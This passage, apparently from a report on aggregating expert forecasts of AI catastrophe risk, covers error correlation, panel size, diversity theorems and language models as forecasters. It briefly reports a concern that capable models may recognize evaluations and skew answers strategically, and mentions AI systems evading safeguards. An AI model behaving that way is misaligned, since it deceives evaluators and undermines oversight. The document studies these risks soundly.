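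Both methods depend on well-informed people knowing that others lack their information. But Karger and colleagues found that in the persuasion tournament, the people most worried about AI overestimated others' long-range forecasts, which would tend to make a pivot lower the panel's estimate. Lowering it would be right if these people had no special knowledge, but wrong if they understood a real danger and merely misjudged their colleagues. The formula treats both cases the same way.

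### Giving similar experts less weight

Hartley and French start from the experts' similarity instead. Estimating a correlation for every pair is difficult, so they use a computer to sort the experts into groups. Their method has four steps:

1. Group experts who gave similar answers to test questions with known values.
2. Fit a probability curve to each expert's low, middle and high figures.
3. Adjust the curves of experts whose test answers were biased or overconfident.
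4. Combine the curves within each group, and then combine the groups.

Four experts in one group therefore have less influence than four experts in separate groups. In a study of what would happen if Iceland's huge 1783 eruption recurred, the method grouped 14 experts by their answers to eight test questions. It found three groups of four and two experts who were each alone in a group. If all five groups counted equally, each of those two experts would have 20 percent of the weight, compared with 7 percent in a simple average. The actual model shifts influence in the same direction, though it doesn't fix the weights this mechanically.

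Hartley and French compared their grouping method with Cooke's, which weights experts by their performance on the test questions. On the eruption panel, Cooke's method gave all the weight to three of the 14 experts. Across 28 studies, Hartley and French hid some of the test questions and used both methods to predict the answers. In 20 studies, the share of true values that fell within the grouping method's ranges was closer to the intended share than it was for Cooke's, but the grouping method's ranges were less informative in 26. Cooke's method scored higher in many of the studies on a measure that combines accuracy with informativeness.

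This comparison can't show how much the grouping helped, because the method also widens the ranges of overconfident experts, which alone could explain the better accuracy. Wilson's earlier finding that models that include correlations predict better supports accounting for dependence more directly.

Another difficulty is that the method groups experts by their answers, not their errors. Four experts who agree because they all know the facts will be grouped together and lose influence, while someone who is badly wrong may gain influence for being different. Hartley and French rely on the adjustment in the third step to limit this danger. But in these studies they let it change an expert's middle estimate only slightly, so someone with a confident wrong answer would keep nearly the same answer with a wider range around it.

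### What the AI panels have collected

| Method | What it needs | What AI panels can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Extremizing | The experts' prior, and either the overlap or resolved questions from which to estimate the right push | No agreed prior for catastrophe; some resolved questions on other subjects |
| Partial-information models | Calibrated forecasts, preferably of many events | Many forecasts, but no evidence of calibration on catastrophe |
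| Pivoting and "surprisingly popular" | Each member's own answer and a prediction of the others' answers | Both, from the persuasion tournament |
| Grouping | Answers from the same people to the same questions, some with known values | Forecasts from LEAP and the tournament, including the tournament's 38 resolved questions |

The persuasion tournament asked participants to predict others' forecasts so that it could use reciprocal scoring, a method that *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) argues for. Hadshar compares the top fifth of each group by reciprocal score with the whole group. The median forecast for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 3 percent among the top fifth of experts and 12 percent among all experts. Among superforecasters, it was 1.82 percent for the top fifth and 2.13 percent for the whole group.

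Giving these high scorers more weight could strengthen the influence of shared information, which pivoting tries to reduce. Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting what others will say, and shared information is the best guide to that. Important private evidence doesn't improve someone's score unless others are likely to have found it too. However, Hadshar cites evidence that people who predict others well also tend to forecast the near future more accurately. It is unknown whether this holds for the distant future, and the top fifth of experts was only five people.

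Nobody appears to have published an estimate of AI risk that uses pivoting, a partial-information model or Bayesian grouping. The Forecasting Research Institute could calculate a pivot from the tournament's records, preferably using predictions made before the participants discussed their forecasts. But it could not check the result soon. The tournament used reciprocal scoring for forecasts beyond 2030, so participants predicted others' answers mainly on questions that are still open.

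LEAP could fill this gap with little extra work. Each monthly survey could include a few questions that resolve within a year and ask respondents for both their own answer and their prediction of the average panelist's answer. The wording would need care. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* discuss an earlier LEAP question that involved predicting a later judgment rather than a direct outcome. The institute initially misreported the answers, then corrected its report.

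### Errors that survive every formula

Pivoting works because shared evidence affects people's own estimates less than it affects their guesses about others. An error that affects both equally cancels out of the gap and so escapes correction. Suppose that, in the work-hours example, everyone also uses too narrow a definition of AI assistance, which lowers every estimate and every guess by 10 points. The average estimate is now 25 and the average guess is 17.5. The gap is still 7.5, so k = 2 gives 40 instead of 50. In symbols, if c is the common error,

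(f + c) + k[(f + c) − (g + c)] = f + k(f − g) + c,

and c remains whatever the value of k.

Weighting the experts differently has the same limit. If a shared error makes every estimate 10 points too low, it also makes any weighted average 10 points too low, as long as the weights add up to 1, even if some are negative. Negative weights helped in the earlier example of Anna, Ben and Carla only because Anna's forecasts contained more of the shared error than Ben's or Carla's, which made the error detectable.

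Methods that add evidence together can make a shared mistake much worse. Suppose the five experts in the opening example have separate evidence, but each triples the odds when their evidence justifies only doubling them. Each expert should have said 9.5 percent instead of 13.6, an error of about four points. The right combined answer is 63 percent, but the formula gives 93, an error of 30 points.

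The Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's resolved questions. Pushing forecasts toward the nearer extreme would have worsened both groups' forecasts of all four AI results, because every forecast was below 50 percent and all four results occurred. For example, squaring the odds would have cut the experts' forecast for the Olympiad gold medal from 8.6 to 0.9 percent.

Outcomes can reveal that a panel's members tend to err in the same direction, and researchers could then adjust later forecasts to offset the error. For example, if a panel's forecasts of AI test scores were too low for several years, researchers might raise its next ones. The same adjustment may not suit forecasts of catastrophe, because a panel can underestimate AI progress without underestimating the danger.

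## Should a panel add more experts or different ones?

If every panelist makes the same error, organizers can recruit people who don't make it, but no formula for combining the existing panel's judgments will remove it. Whether recruiting different people works better than adding more similar experts depends on how closely the newcomers' errors correlate with those of existing members, and on how much less accurate the newcomers are.

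### Two camps

If 20 equally accurate experts come from one camp and their errors correlate at 0.6, perhaps because they trained in the same laboratories, they count as 1.6 independent experts. A hundred experts from the same camp would count as 1.7. Replacing ten of the original 20 with people from a second camp raises the count to 2.7, if the newcomers' errors correlate at 0.6 with one another but only at 0.1 with those of the first camp.

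With m experts in each of two camps, everyone has m − 1 colleagues in their own camp and m people in the other. Averaging the products of all pairs of errors, as before, gives

effective number = 2m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ_within + mρ_between].

For m = 10, this is 20 / (1 + 5.4 + 1), or 2.7. The same reasoning covers other mixtures, if any two camps' errors correlate at 0.1:

| Panel | Effective number |
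|---|---|
| 20 from one camp | 1.61 |
| 100 from one camp | 1.66 |
| 19 from one camp, 1 from another | 1.75 |
| 10 from each of two camps | 2.70 |
| 5 from each of four camps | 4.08 |
| 90 from one camp, 10 from another, each person counting equally | 1.95 |
| The same 100 people, each camp counting equally | 2.77 |

Replacing one of the 20 with an outsider improves precision more than adding 80 insiders. The last two rows show that organizers can also correct for a lopsided panel by averaging each camp separately and then averaging the two results. This works only if they know who belongs to which camp and the camps are about equally accurate.

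The gain depends heavily on the correlation between camps. If it were 0.5 instead of 0.1, ten experts from each camp would count as only 1.75 independent experts. Two camps that disagree strongly may still give highly correlated answers to some questions. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, skeptics and concerned participants disagreed widely about the risk of catastrophe but gave almost the same chance that AI would outperform people by 2100. Adding one of these camps to the other might have contributed little new information to a forecast of AI's abilities.

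### How much accuracy is difference worth?

People from outside a field often know less about it, but replacing an expert with an outsider can still make a panel's average more accurate. Suppose a panel has two experts, each with an error variance of 1, whose errors correlate at 0.8. Their average has an error variance of (1 + 1 + 1.6)/4, or 0.90. If an outsider with independent errors and variance v replaces one of them, the variance becomes (1 + v)/4, which is below 0.90 as long as v is below 2.6. The outsider's typical error can therefore be up to 1.6 times as large as that of the expert who left. If the outsider's errors correlate at 0.3 with those of the remaining expert, the limit on v falls to 1.8.

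Replacing one of a panel's n experts with an independent outsider improves the average if the outsider's error variance is less than 1 + 2(n − 1)ρ times an expert's, where ρ is the correlation between the experts' errors. With 20 experts and a correlation of 0.6, the limit is 23.8, so even a very poor forecaster would improve the average. But one person in 20 has little influence, so an outsider who was always exactly right would lower the variance of the average only from 0.62 to 0.56 of a single expert's.

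Hogarth's formula for validity leads to similar advice, which Broomell and Budescu summarize as follows: a new expert who lowers the group's average correlation improves the group more than one who merely has the highest validity. If five experts each have a validity of 0.6 and their estimates correlate at 0.6 with one another, their average has a validity of 0.73. Adding a sixth expert with a validity of 0.7 and a correlation of 0.7 with the others raises it to 0.74. Adding instead a sixth with a validity of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.3 raises it to 0.76, the same as averaging 20 experts of the original kind.

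Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) reach much the same conclusion for crowds whose members may be biased. They find that the best judge to add is the one who differs most from the rest, even if that judge is somewhat less skilled. They also warn that a simple average is not always wise when organizers don't choose members at random, and organizers of AI panels never do. For large groups, *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* finds that the best composition trades accuracy against diversity at a constant rate.

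The right mixture also depends on group size. According to *Optimal Forecasting Groups*, a small group should consist mostly of the most accurate type of forecaster, and a large group mostly of the type whose members' errors have the lowest covariance. In an invented example, the error variance is 1 for specialists and 2 for generalists. The covariance is 0.6 between two specialists' errors, 0.3 between two generalists' and 0.1 between a specialist's and a generalist's. The best group of three then has two specialists and one generalist. In a very large group, individual errors average out and only shared errors matter, so the best mixture is two specialists to every five generalists.

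However, adding an expert with a different view does not by itself make the panel's average more accurate. The three experts in the first example of shared error said 20, 30 and 40 when the truth was 50. Adding a fourth who says 60 reduces the squared error of the average from 400 to 156, while adding one who says 0 instead increases it to 756. Either estimate is 30 points from the old average and raises the spread from 66.7 to 218.75.

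The identity that links spread to accuracy is also called the Diversity Prediction Theorem, and people often cite it in favor of diverse groups. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, objects that ability and diversity have unequal roles in it. If all members are exactly right, their average is right with no spread, but no amount of spread guarantees an accurate average. An organizer who looks only for unusual forecasts is as likely to find the person who says 0 as the one who says 60.

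### Can a diverse team beat a team of the best?

Hong and Page make a much stronger claim for diversity in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They model a group of people searching for the best solution to a problem. Each person improves the current solution if possible and passes it on, until nobody can improve it further.

Romaniega gives a small example, which one can read as a team working on four designs for a safeguard:

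| Design | Worth | Solver 1 turns it into | Solver 2 turns it into | Solver 3 turns it into |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | B | A | B |
| B | 1/2 | B | C | B |
| C | 3/4 | D | C | C |
| D | 1 | D | D | D |

Working alone, Solver 1 does best, reaching an average worth of 0.75 across the four starting points, compared with 0.69 for each of the others. But from design A, Solver 1 gets only as far as B, and three copies of it would stop there too. If Solver 2 joins, the pair goes from A to B, then to C, and then to D.

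The theorem generalizes this example under several assumptions:

- All solvers agree on what each solution is worth, and nobody ever makes a solution worse.
- One solution is best, and no two are worth the same.
- Every solver sometimes stops short of the best solution.
- Whenever one solver is stuck short of the best solution, somebody else in the pool can improve on it.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.
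- The pool contains unlimited copies of each solver, and several copies together do no better than one.

Under these assumptions, a large enough group of solvers drawn at random will outperform an equally large group of the best solvers from a much larger draw.

Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, argues that this theorem merely restates its assumptions. Thompson imagines six solvers, one for each face of a die. A group picked by fifty rolls almost certainly includes all six, who together always find the best solution. Ten thousand rolls will pick the best solver far more than fifty times, so the best fifty picks are all copies of that solver, who sometimes gets stuck. Page had recommended considering the theorem when hiring 200 people from thousands of applicants. Thompson answers that real applicants don't come in identical copies, and that the theorem doesn't cover a team that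 includes only some of the available solvers.

Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation in which solvers search a ring of 2,000 points for the highest value. Each solver follows a short list of step lengths. A solver with the list 4, 9, 2 checks the point four ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then tries nine, then two, and continues until no step helps. Thompson reproduced the result that ten random solvers beat the ten best individual solvers, but doubted that diversity explained it. Groups whose members were chosen to differ as much as possible on Hong and Page's measure did worse than the median random group.

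*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Page showed that a rule for ties fixes an error Thompson had found in the theorem, and that others have found diverse groups that regularly beat random ones. Grim and colleagues regard the simulation as the main evidence and the theorem as only a partial explanation of it. In their own version of the simulation, nine random solvers reached an average value of 94.8 and the nine best reached 92.5. The random group won in 97.6 percent of 1,000 runs.

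But further experiments by Grim and colleagues limit what this result implies about experts. In the original simulation, the value at each point is random, so a solver who does well on one ring is no more likely than others to do well on the next. Such a solver is lucky rather than expert, because an expert should be able to succeed on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers made neighboring points similar in value, some solvers who did well on one ring also did well on others, and groups of these experts typically beat the more diverse groups.

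Romaniega goes further, answering Thompson's critics and proving a theorem of the same kind in which ability beats diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that Hong and Page's models don't reliably show when. Mayo-Wilson's modest reading, that the best individuals do not necessarily make the best team, survives these objections. A coach who picks the fastest runners for a relay might assume they do.

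### Why a search differs from an average

Hong and Page's modest result does not carry over to a panel that averages probabilities. In their model, everyone can see whether a new solution is better, so the group keeps good ideas and discards bad ones without harm. Nobody can check a forecast of catastrophe this way. If one panelist has the right probability and 19 are wrong, the group in the model would keep the right answer, but averaging gives it only a twentieth of the weight.

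Diversity also helps problem solving and averaging in different ways. In *Making the Difference*, Page attributes the gains in problem solving to combinations of tools that achieve more together than separately, and distinguishes them from portfolio effects. Averaging is a portfolio effect because it helps only to the extent that errors offset one another. Page argues that diversity improves predictions too, but that claim has to rest on the correlations between errors, not on the search theorem.

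Panels do some searching before they average their estimates, as the discussion groups in Buenos Aires did. A panel that lists ways an AI system might evade its safeguards is also searching, and one unusual member may find a route that everyone else missed. The panel still has to forecast how likely that route is, and a group persuaded by an argument may still be wrong.

### What advice on panel size is based on

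A common rule for Delphi studies is 5 to 20 experts. Morgan, Wason and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters*, reviewed 41 publications on elicitation for clinical trials and report that the most common protocols recommend 4 to 10, because larger groups are hard to manage, which may lower the quality of each person's answers. They also cite an argument that each further expert adds less beyond 12. But by the variance formula, each expert adds less than the one before from the start, with no threshold at 12. Most of the publications gave little or no reason for the number of experts they used.

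Evidence from forecasts with known outcomes supports small panels too. In *Aggregating Subjective Forecasts*, Ashton and Ashton (1985) took forecasts of *Time* magazine's advertising sales from 13 people who worked for other magazines at the same company, Time, Inc., and averaged them in every possible combination.

| Forecasters averaged | Average error | Error of the worst combination |
|---|---|---|
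| 1 | 10.5% | 20.2% |
| 2 | 8.9% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 7.7% | 12.6% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.4% |
| 13 | 7.2% | 7.2% |

Five forecasters achieved 85 percent of the improvement that all 13 did. Larger groups also protect against an unlucky choice of people, as the right-hand column shows. The column probably exaggerates this benefit, because every group is drawn from the same 13 forecasters, so larger groups necessarily share more members.

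Diebold and colleagues found a similar pattern among US economic forecasters. As more forecasts were averaged, the mean squared error of the average leveled off at about 80 percent of a single forecaster's for economic growth and 60 percent for inflation. Those figures imply correlations of about 0.8 and 0.6 between forecasters' errors.

Majority votes can become less accurate as a group grows. The Santa Fe Institute describes a model in which moderate-sized groups beat larger ones on a mix of mostly easy and some hard questions. For example, if each voter is right 90 percent of the time on four out of five questions and 40 percent of the time on the fifth, the majority of a group of five is right 86 percent of the time, but the majority of a very large group is right only 80 percent of the time. Averages of estimates don't become less accurate as the group grows when all members are equally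 accurate and equally correlated.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour workshop run by SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. The organizers invited 20 cybersecurity experts to estimate how much AI would help criminals create malware. Eleven accepted and seven answered every question. The organizers split participants into two groups, because groups of more than five tend not to use everyone's opinion, and put colleagues from the same organization in different groups. They later excluded the answers of two people who had misunderstood the question. On a panel this small, one such mistake can noticeably change the average.

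The Delphi study's 272 experts, LEAP's 339 and the 2023 survey's 2,778 respondents are at the other extreme. The difference is partly due to the time each method takes. A survey respondent fills in an online form once. SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports that a full elicitation for a single risk model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work, and that few people know both AI and the relevant danger well enough to do it.

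### The best size when experts cost money

Suppose each expert costs c, measured in the same units as squared error. If c is 0.005 and a single expert's error variance is 1, then hiring one more person is worthwhile only if it lowers the variance of the average by at least half a percent of that expert's variance. The organizer wants to minimize

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n] + cn.

Adding experts reduces the first term at a rate of σ²(1 − ρ)/n² and increases the second at a rate of c. The total is lowest where these rates are equal:

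n = √[σ²(1 − ρ)/c].

With σ² = 1 and c = 0.005, the best panel size is 14 if the experts' errors are independent and 10 if they correlate at 0.5. Correlation has a much larger effect on the variance of the panel's average, which is 0.07 for the 14 independent experts and 0.55 for the 10 correlated ones.

If experts in both camps charge the same fee, replacing ten of 20 insiders with people from the second camp lowers the variance from 0.62 to 0.37 at no extra cost. This 0.25 reduction is worth 50 expert fees, so the organizer could pay each newcomer up to six times the usual fee. Expanding the panel from 20 insiders to 100 would cost 80 more fees and lower the variance by only 0.016.

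The formula also explains why online surveys are large. If an answer costs a hundredth as much, the best panel is ten times as large, or 100 people at a correlation of 0.5. Organizers with a fixed budget must choose between more people and more time from each. In the earlier example with σ = 20 and ρ = 0.2, the average of 300 experts typically misses by 9.0 points. Ten experts would do equally well if longer study reduced their shared error from 8.9 to 7.0 points without changing their individual errors. No one has measured whether a month of study has that effect on AI forecasts. It could also increase their shared error if all ten read the same papers.

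### Good reasons for a large panel

A panel of hundreds makes sense when researchers want more than a single accurate average, such as a comparison between groups. A study needs about 140 people from each of two professions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of a third of a standard deviation between them. Most of LEAP's professional groups are only about half that size, although its panel is large for expert elicitation.

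A panel can also be used to find out what experts believe, whether or not they are right. If half of a field thinks companies should slow down AI development, a random sample of 20 estimates that share to within about 22 percentage points either way, and a sample of 300 to within about 6. Errors that experts share about AI don't distort this estimate, because it measures only their opinions. For the same reason, correlation between their judgments doesn't reduce a large sample to the equivalent of a few independent experts. The researchers still need a representative sample, and a low response rate can bias even a survey of thousands.

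Large panels are also more likely to include someone with a rare argument. If one expert in a hundred knows of an overlooked danger, a panel of 20 has an 18 percent chance of including one, and a panel of 300 has a 95 percent chance. But someone still has to notice the argument, because it won't be visible in the panel's median answer. If the argument is known only in a field that the organizers left out, adding more experts from the same fields won't help.

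A large panel gives researchers more people to choose from once some questions have resolved and they can see who was accurate. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* studied people's estimates of correlations and found the greatest improvement when it averaged only the estimates of those who did particularly well individually. This approach is of limited use for AI risk, because a good short-term record is weak evidence that someone's forecasts of catastrophe are accurate.

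### What to recruit for

A panel gains most from adding an expert whose evidence has errors unrelated to those in the evidence it already has. In Broomell and Budescu's model, correlation between pieces of evidence increased agreement among judges more than similar ways of weighing the evidence did. If all the panelists rely on AI test scores, adding someone who handles insurance claims for cyberattacks might therefore help more than adding someone with an unusual opinion who also relies on test scores. The claims could be misleading too, but probably for other reasons.

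Experts can also differ in their methods. *Combining forecasts* advises using substantially different methods that draw on different information, preferably five or more methods. The economic forecasts are consistent with this advice. Diebold and colleagues suggest that averaging helps more with inflation than with growth because forecasters have to consider a wider range of models for inflation. For AI risk, one person might start from how often new technologies have caused mass deaths, another might break an attack down into steps, and a third might study how quickly institutions respond to warnings. But if all three rely on the same forecast of AI progress, they will still share its error.

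An expert's discipline is a convenient but weak guide to their evidence and methods. The four professions in LEAP gave similar forecasts on most questions. Eminence can also be a poor guide. When Ashton and Ashton gave more weight to forecasters who ranked higher in the company, the average of all 13 was less accurate than a typical equally weighted average of seven. Weights based on an experienced executive's opinion of who would forecast well were much more accurate, reducing the error to below 6 percent.

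Demographic variety is further from what the mathematics measures. In Hong and Page's simulation, "diversity" means only that two lists of step lengths have different numbers in the same positions. Thompson points out that one could call the same quantity "hostility" and conclude that teams should consist of people who dislike one another. Grim and colleagues note that UCLA cited Hong and Page's work to support a diversity requirement, and that a brief to the US Supreme Court used it to argue for diversity in the armed forces.

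A person's country, age or background can still matter to a forecast when it gives them different evidence. Someone who investigates fraud in Lagos may know of uses of AI that nobody in San Francisco has seen. Fairness is also a reason to include people whom AI will affect, whether or not they make the average more accurate. But panelists of different nationalities, ages and professions may all follow the same few researchers online.

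Before sending the second half of their invitations, organizers could ask the first 20 panelists which sources changed their forecasts most, and then invite people who work with sources that nobody named. A few questions that resolve within months would also give a rough idea of whether the new panelists' errors differ from the original panel's. LEAP already collects written explanations every month, so its organizers could begin by listing the sources panelists cite.

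## Can language models add independent viewpoints?

Organizers who can't find enough different experts can also put their questions to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. These models are cheap to use and can answer many questions without a break. But different models learn from much of the same text, including text by the experts whose errors organizers want to offset.

### Why organizers turn to models

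Expert elicitation is a lot of work for the experts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a study of AI-assisted hacking, and nine agreed to take part. A full set of answers for one attack scenario required 50 estimates, each with a range and reasons. The experts covered one of the study's nine scenarios, while a language model covered all nine.

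Models have also become accurate forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting skill. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* cites a 2024 experiment in which 12 models together were as accurate as a crowd of about 900 people in a forecasting tournament.

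These results may not carry over to AI risk. Jackson and colleagues point out that ForecastBench has not yet targeted the technical questions that matter most there. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable models made worse forecasts of quantities that grow faster and faster and may suddenly change course, a pattern common in epidemics and finance. If the dangers of AI follow that pattern, the strongest models may share an error that weaker ones lack.

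### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026 the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of risk forecasts by language models. It uses the four eligible models, limited to one per model family, that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

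In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches, reads sources, and submits probabilities with a short explanation and a list of the key sources. The institute repeats the exercise every week and reports the unweighted median. When it asked each model to assume faster AI progress, at the upper quartile of the model's own six-month forecast, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4.

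On September 10, the models' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47 percent by 2030, 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100. LEAP's experts had given 0.3, 2 and 5 percent on a similar question. The models answered more than two months later and could read newer evidence, which may explain part of the gap. Like disagreement among human experts, the gap doesn't show independence.

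The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 percent for Opus 5 to 7.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra, with a median of 6 percent. The median is the average of the middle two forecasts, and since neither of those exceeds 7.5 percent, both must be at least 4.5 percent. Three of the four forecasts are therefore between 4.5 and 7.5 percent, well above Opus 5's. As with a human panel, this spread does not measure any error that all four share.

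The lists of sources could reveal some of that error, since all four models may rely on the same reports. A model that searches for estimates of AI risk may well find LEAP's. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends reporting how much the models in a group differ and how much their evidence overlaps. The institute could calculate the overlap from the sources that AIRO's models submit each week.

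### Do different models make the same mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions on two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and one with 349. The researchers measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On the smaller leaderboard, the models matched 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. On the larger one, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

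More accurate models made more similar mistakes. On the smaller leaderboard, when two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their mistakes matched over 13 percentage points more often. Coming from the same company added only 2 points. On the larger leaderboard, the effect was about 5 points for accuracy and 7 for coming from the same company. By choosing the most capable models, AIRO may therefore get models whose errors are especially similar. But faulty answer keys could explain part of the accuracy effect. When a key is wrong, good models agree on the right answer, and the researchers count this as a shared mistake.

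Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that also uses the probability each model gives to each answer. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will agree on at least 81 percent of questions, so the measure removes the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

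The similarity score is 0 when models agree only as often as unrelated models of the same accuracy would. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so question difficulty does not explain the trend.

The effective-number formula needs a correlation between errors, which neither of these measures provides. Kim and colleagues came closer. They had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions and compared those ratings with human ratings. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65. But the human ratings are opinions too, and any oddity in them would raise this figure.

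*The Oracle's Fingerprint* compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The errors correlated at 0.77 on average, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The paper gives 1.3, but that is the limit for any number of models correlated this strongly. Earlier research found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but on different questions.

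Yes-or-no outcomes also make forecasters' errors correlate even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose two forecasters both correctly give each of 100 events a 30 percent chance, and 30 happen. Their errors are identical on every question, so they correlate at 1, yet neither could have done better with the available evidence. The correlation of 0.77 therefore overstates how many avoidable mistakes the models share.

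Some models do add something new. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* looks for the best combination of five forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. Its scoring gives 0 points for always answering 50 percent and 100 for perfect foresight. The best combination had one forecast each from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, and two from an open model that the researchers had trained to forecast. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, even though different companies make them. Excluding Grok 4, which was only third in accuracy, lowered it by 1.7 points because its forecasts differed more from the rest. The researchers chose and scored the combination on the same questions, so its advantage would probably be smaller on new ones.

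### Asking the same model again

The cheapest way to enlarge a panel of models is to ask one model many times. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this on Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. Fifteen small models gave 2.5 million answers to 529 questions. The researchers measured errors in powers of ten and divided each one into three parts:

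error = the model's overall bias + its further error on that question + random variation.

In the median model, the second part made up 91 percent of the variance. Averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced the error by only 1.7 percent. If the answers to each question had been too high as often as too low, averaging would have reduced it by 74 to 79 percent.

Mixing five different models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6 percent compared with teams of copies of a single model. But none of the 4,928 mixtures checked was significantly better than a team made up entirely of the best model. One cause is that all 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which explained about a sixth of the question-specific error.

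Debate did not help much. After three rounds, disagreement within a team had fallen by 93 percent, but the error on each question had barely changed. Models that revised their answers without seeing any other answers improved at least as much. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes a study in which discussion did improve accuracy in groups of different models, but not in groups of copies of the same model.

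| Source | What the models did | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 models forecast events | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Kim and colleagues | 20 models rated job applicants | about 0.65 | 1.5 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 estimates from one small model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 estimates from different small models | 0.59 | 1.7 |

If AIRO's four models had error correlations between 0.59 and 0.77, they would be worth 1.2 to 1.4 independent models. This is only a guess, because AIRO's models are much more capable than those in the table and they search the web.

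### Simulated experts and human ones

Murray and colleagues had one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five cybersecurity specialists by giving it a description of each. They compared its answers with those of the nine human experts on a scenario in which criminals use AI to attack small and medium-sized businesses with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

The simulated experts' estimates of the probability that each step of the attack succeeds were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70 percent lower. These differences compound, because the total risk is the number of attackers times the attacks per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per attack. If the simulated experts' estimates of the three quantities were each half the human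 ones, their total would be an eighth of the human total. The human experts expected much larger increases in risk from AI than the simulated experts did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

The simulated experts also disagreed less with one another than the human experts did. Murray and colleagues say this could be genuine agreement or a lack of diversity. Early trials favor a lack of diversity, because combining the answers and running another round did not noticeably improve the estimates. Describing five specialists to a model doesn't give it their private experience. Some estimates were also inconsistent, with a more capable AI system rated as adding less risk than a weaker one, though the researchers may have misranked the difficulty of the test tasks.

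Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The paper by Murray and colleagues that sets out the method lists four checks on the simulated experts. One used a known quantity, the time human teams had needed to solve hacking problems. Two tested whether estimates moved in sensible directions, and the last compared them with estimates from human groups. A model could pass all four and still be wrong about the risk. How closely models match people also varies between studies. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) mentions earlier work in which models' ratings of future scenarios correlated only moderately with human ratings.

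Some participants in the 2026 workshop on AI risk modeling were wary of simulated experts because the approach is new and lacks validation. But interest in testing them was also strong because suitable human experts are so scarce. Jackson and colleagues add that a model's estimates reflect its training data and may be biased toward situations that the data cover well. They also worry about circularity, because the system estimating the danger is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. More capable models may recognize an evaluation and may skew their answers strategically. Policymakers might give even accurate models less weight than human experts.

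### Do models repeat human errors?

A panel of models adds less to a panel of people when the two groups make the same mistakes. Combining two equally accurate panel averages halves the error variance if their errors are uncorrelated, but lowers it by only 5 percent if the errors correlate at 0.9.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* sorts the Metaculus questions into five topics and compares how far people's and models' forecasts were too high or too low on each. On questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the two groups' errors by topic correlated at 0.87. Both groups' technology forecasts were about 25 percentage points too high on average. The paper concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training data.

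The evidence for this is weak. Five topics are too few for a reliable correlation, and the technology result is based on only 16 questions. People and models also forecast many of the same events, so if unusually few of those 16 events happened, both groups' forecasts would look too high. On later questions the correlation was −0.28, but with only 60 questions that could be due to chance. The models also did not simply reproduce the crowd's forecasts, since the crowd's average squared error was about half that of the best model.

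The concern that models inherit their views from people is greater for AI catastrophe than for most subjects. A model can learn from records how often elections surprise people, but for AI catastrophe it has only people's arguments and estimates. Nobody appears to have measured how closely models' errors match those of AI risk panelists, even on short-term questions about AI that have already resolved. LEAP's questions could be used to measure this if models answered them before the outcomes were known.

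### When panelists consult the same model

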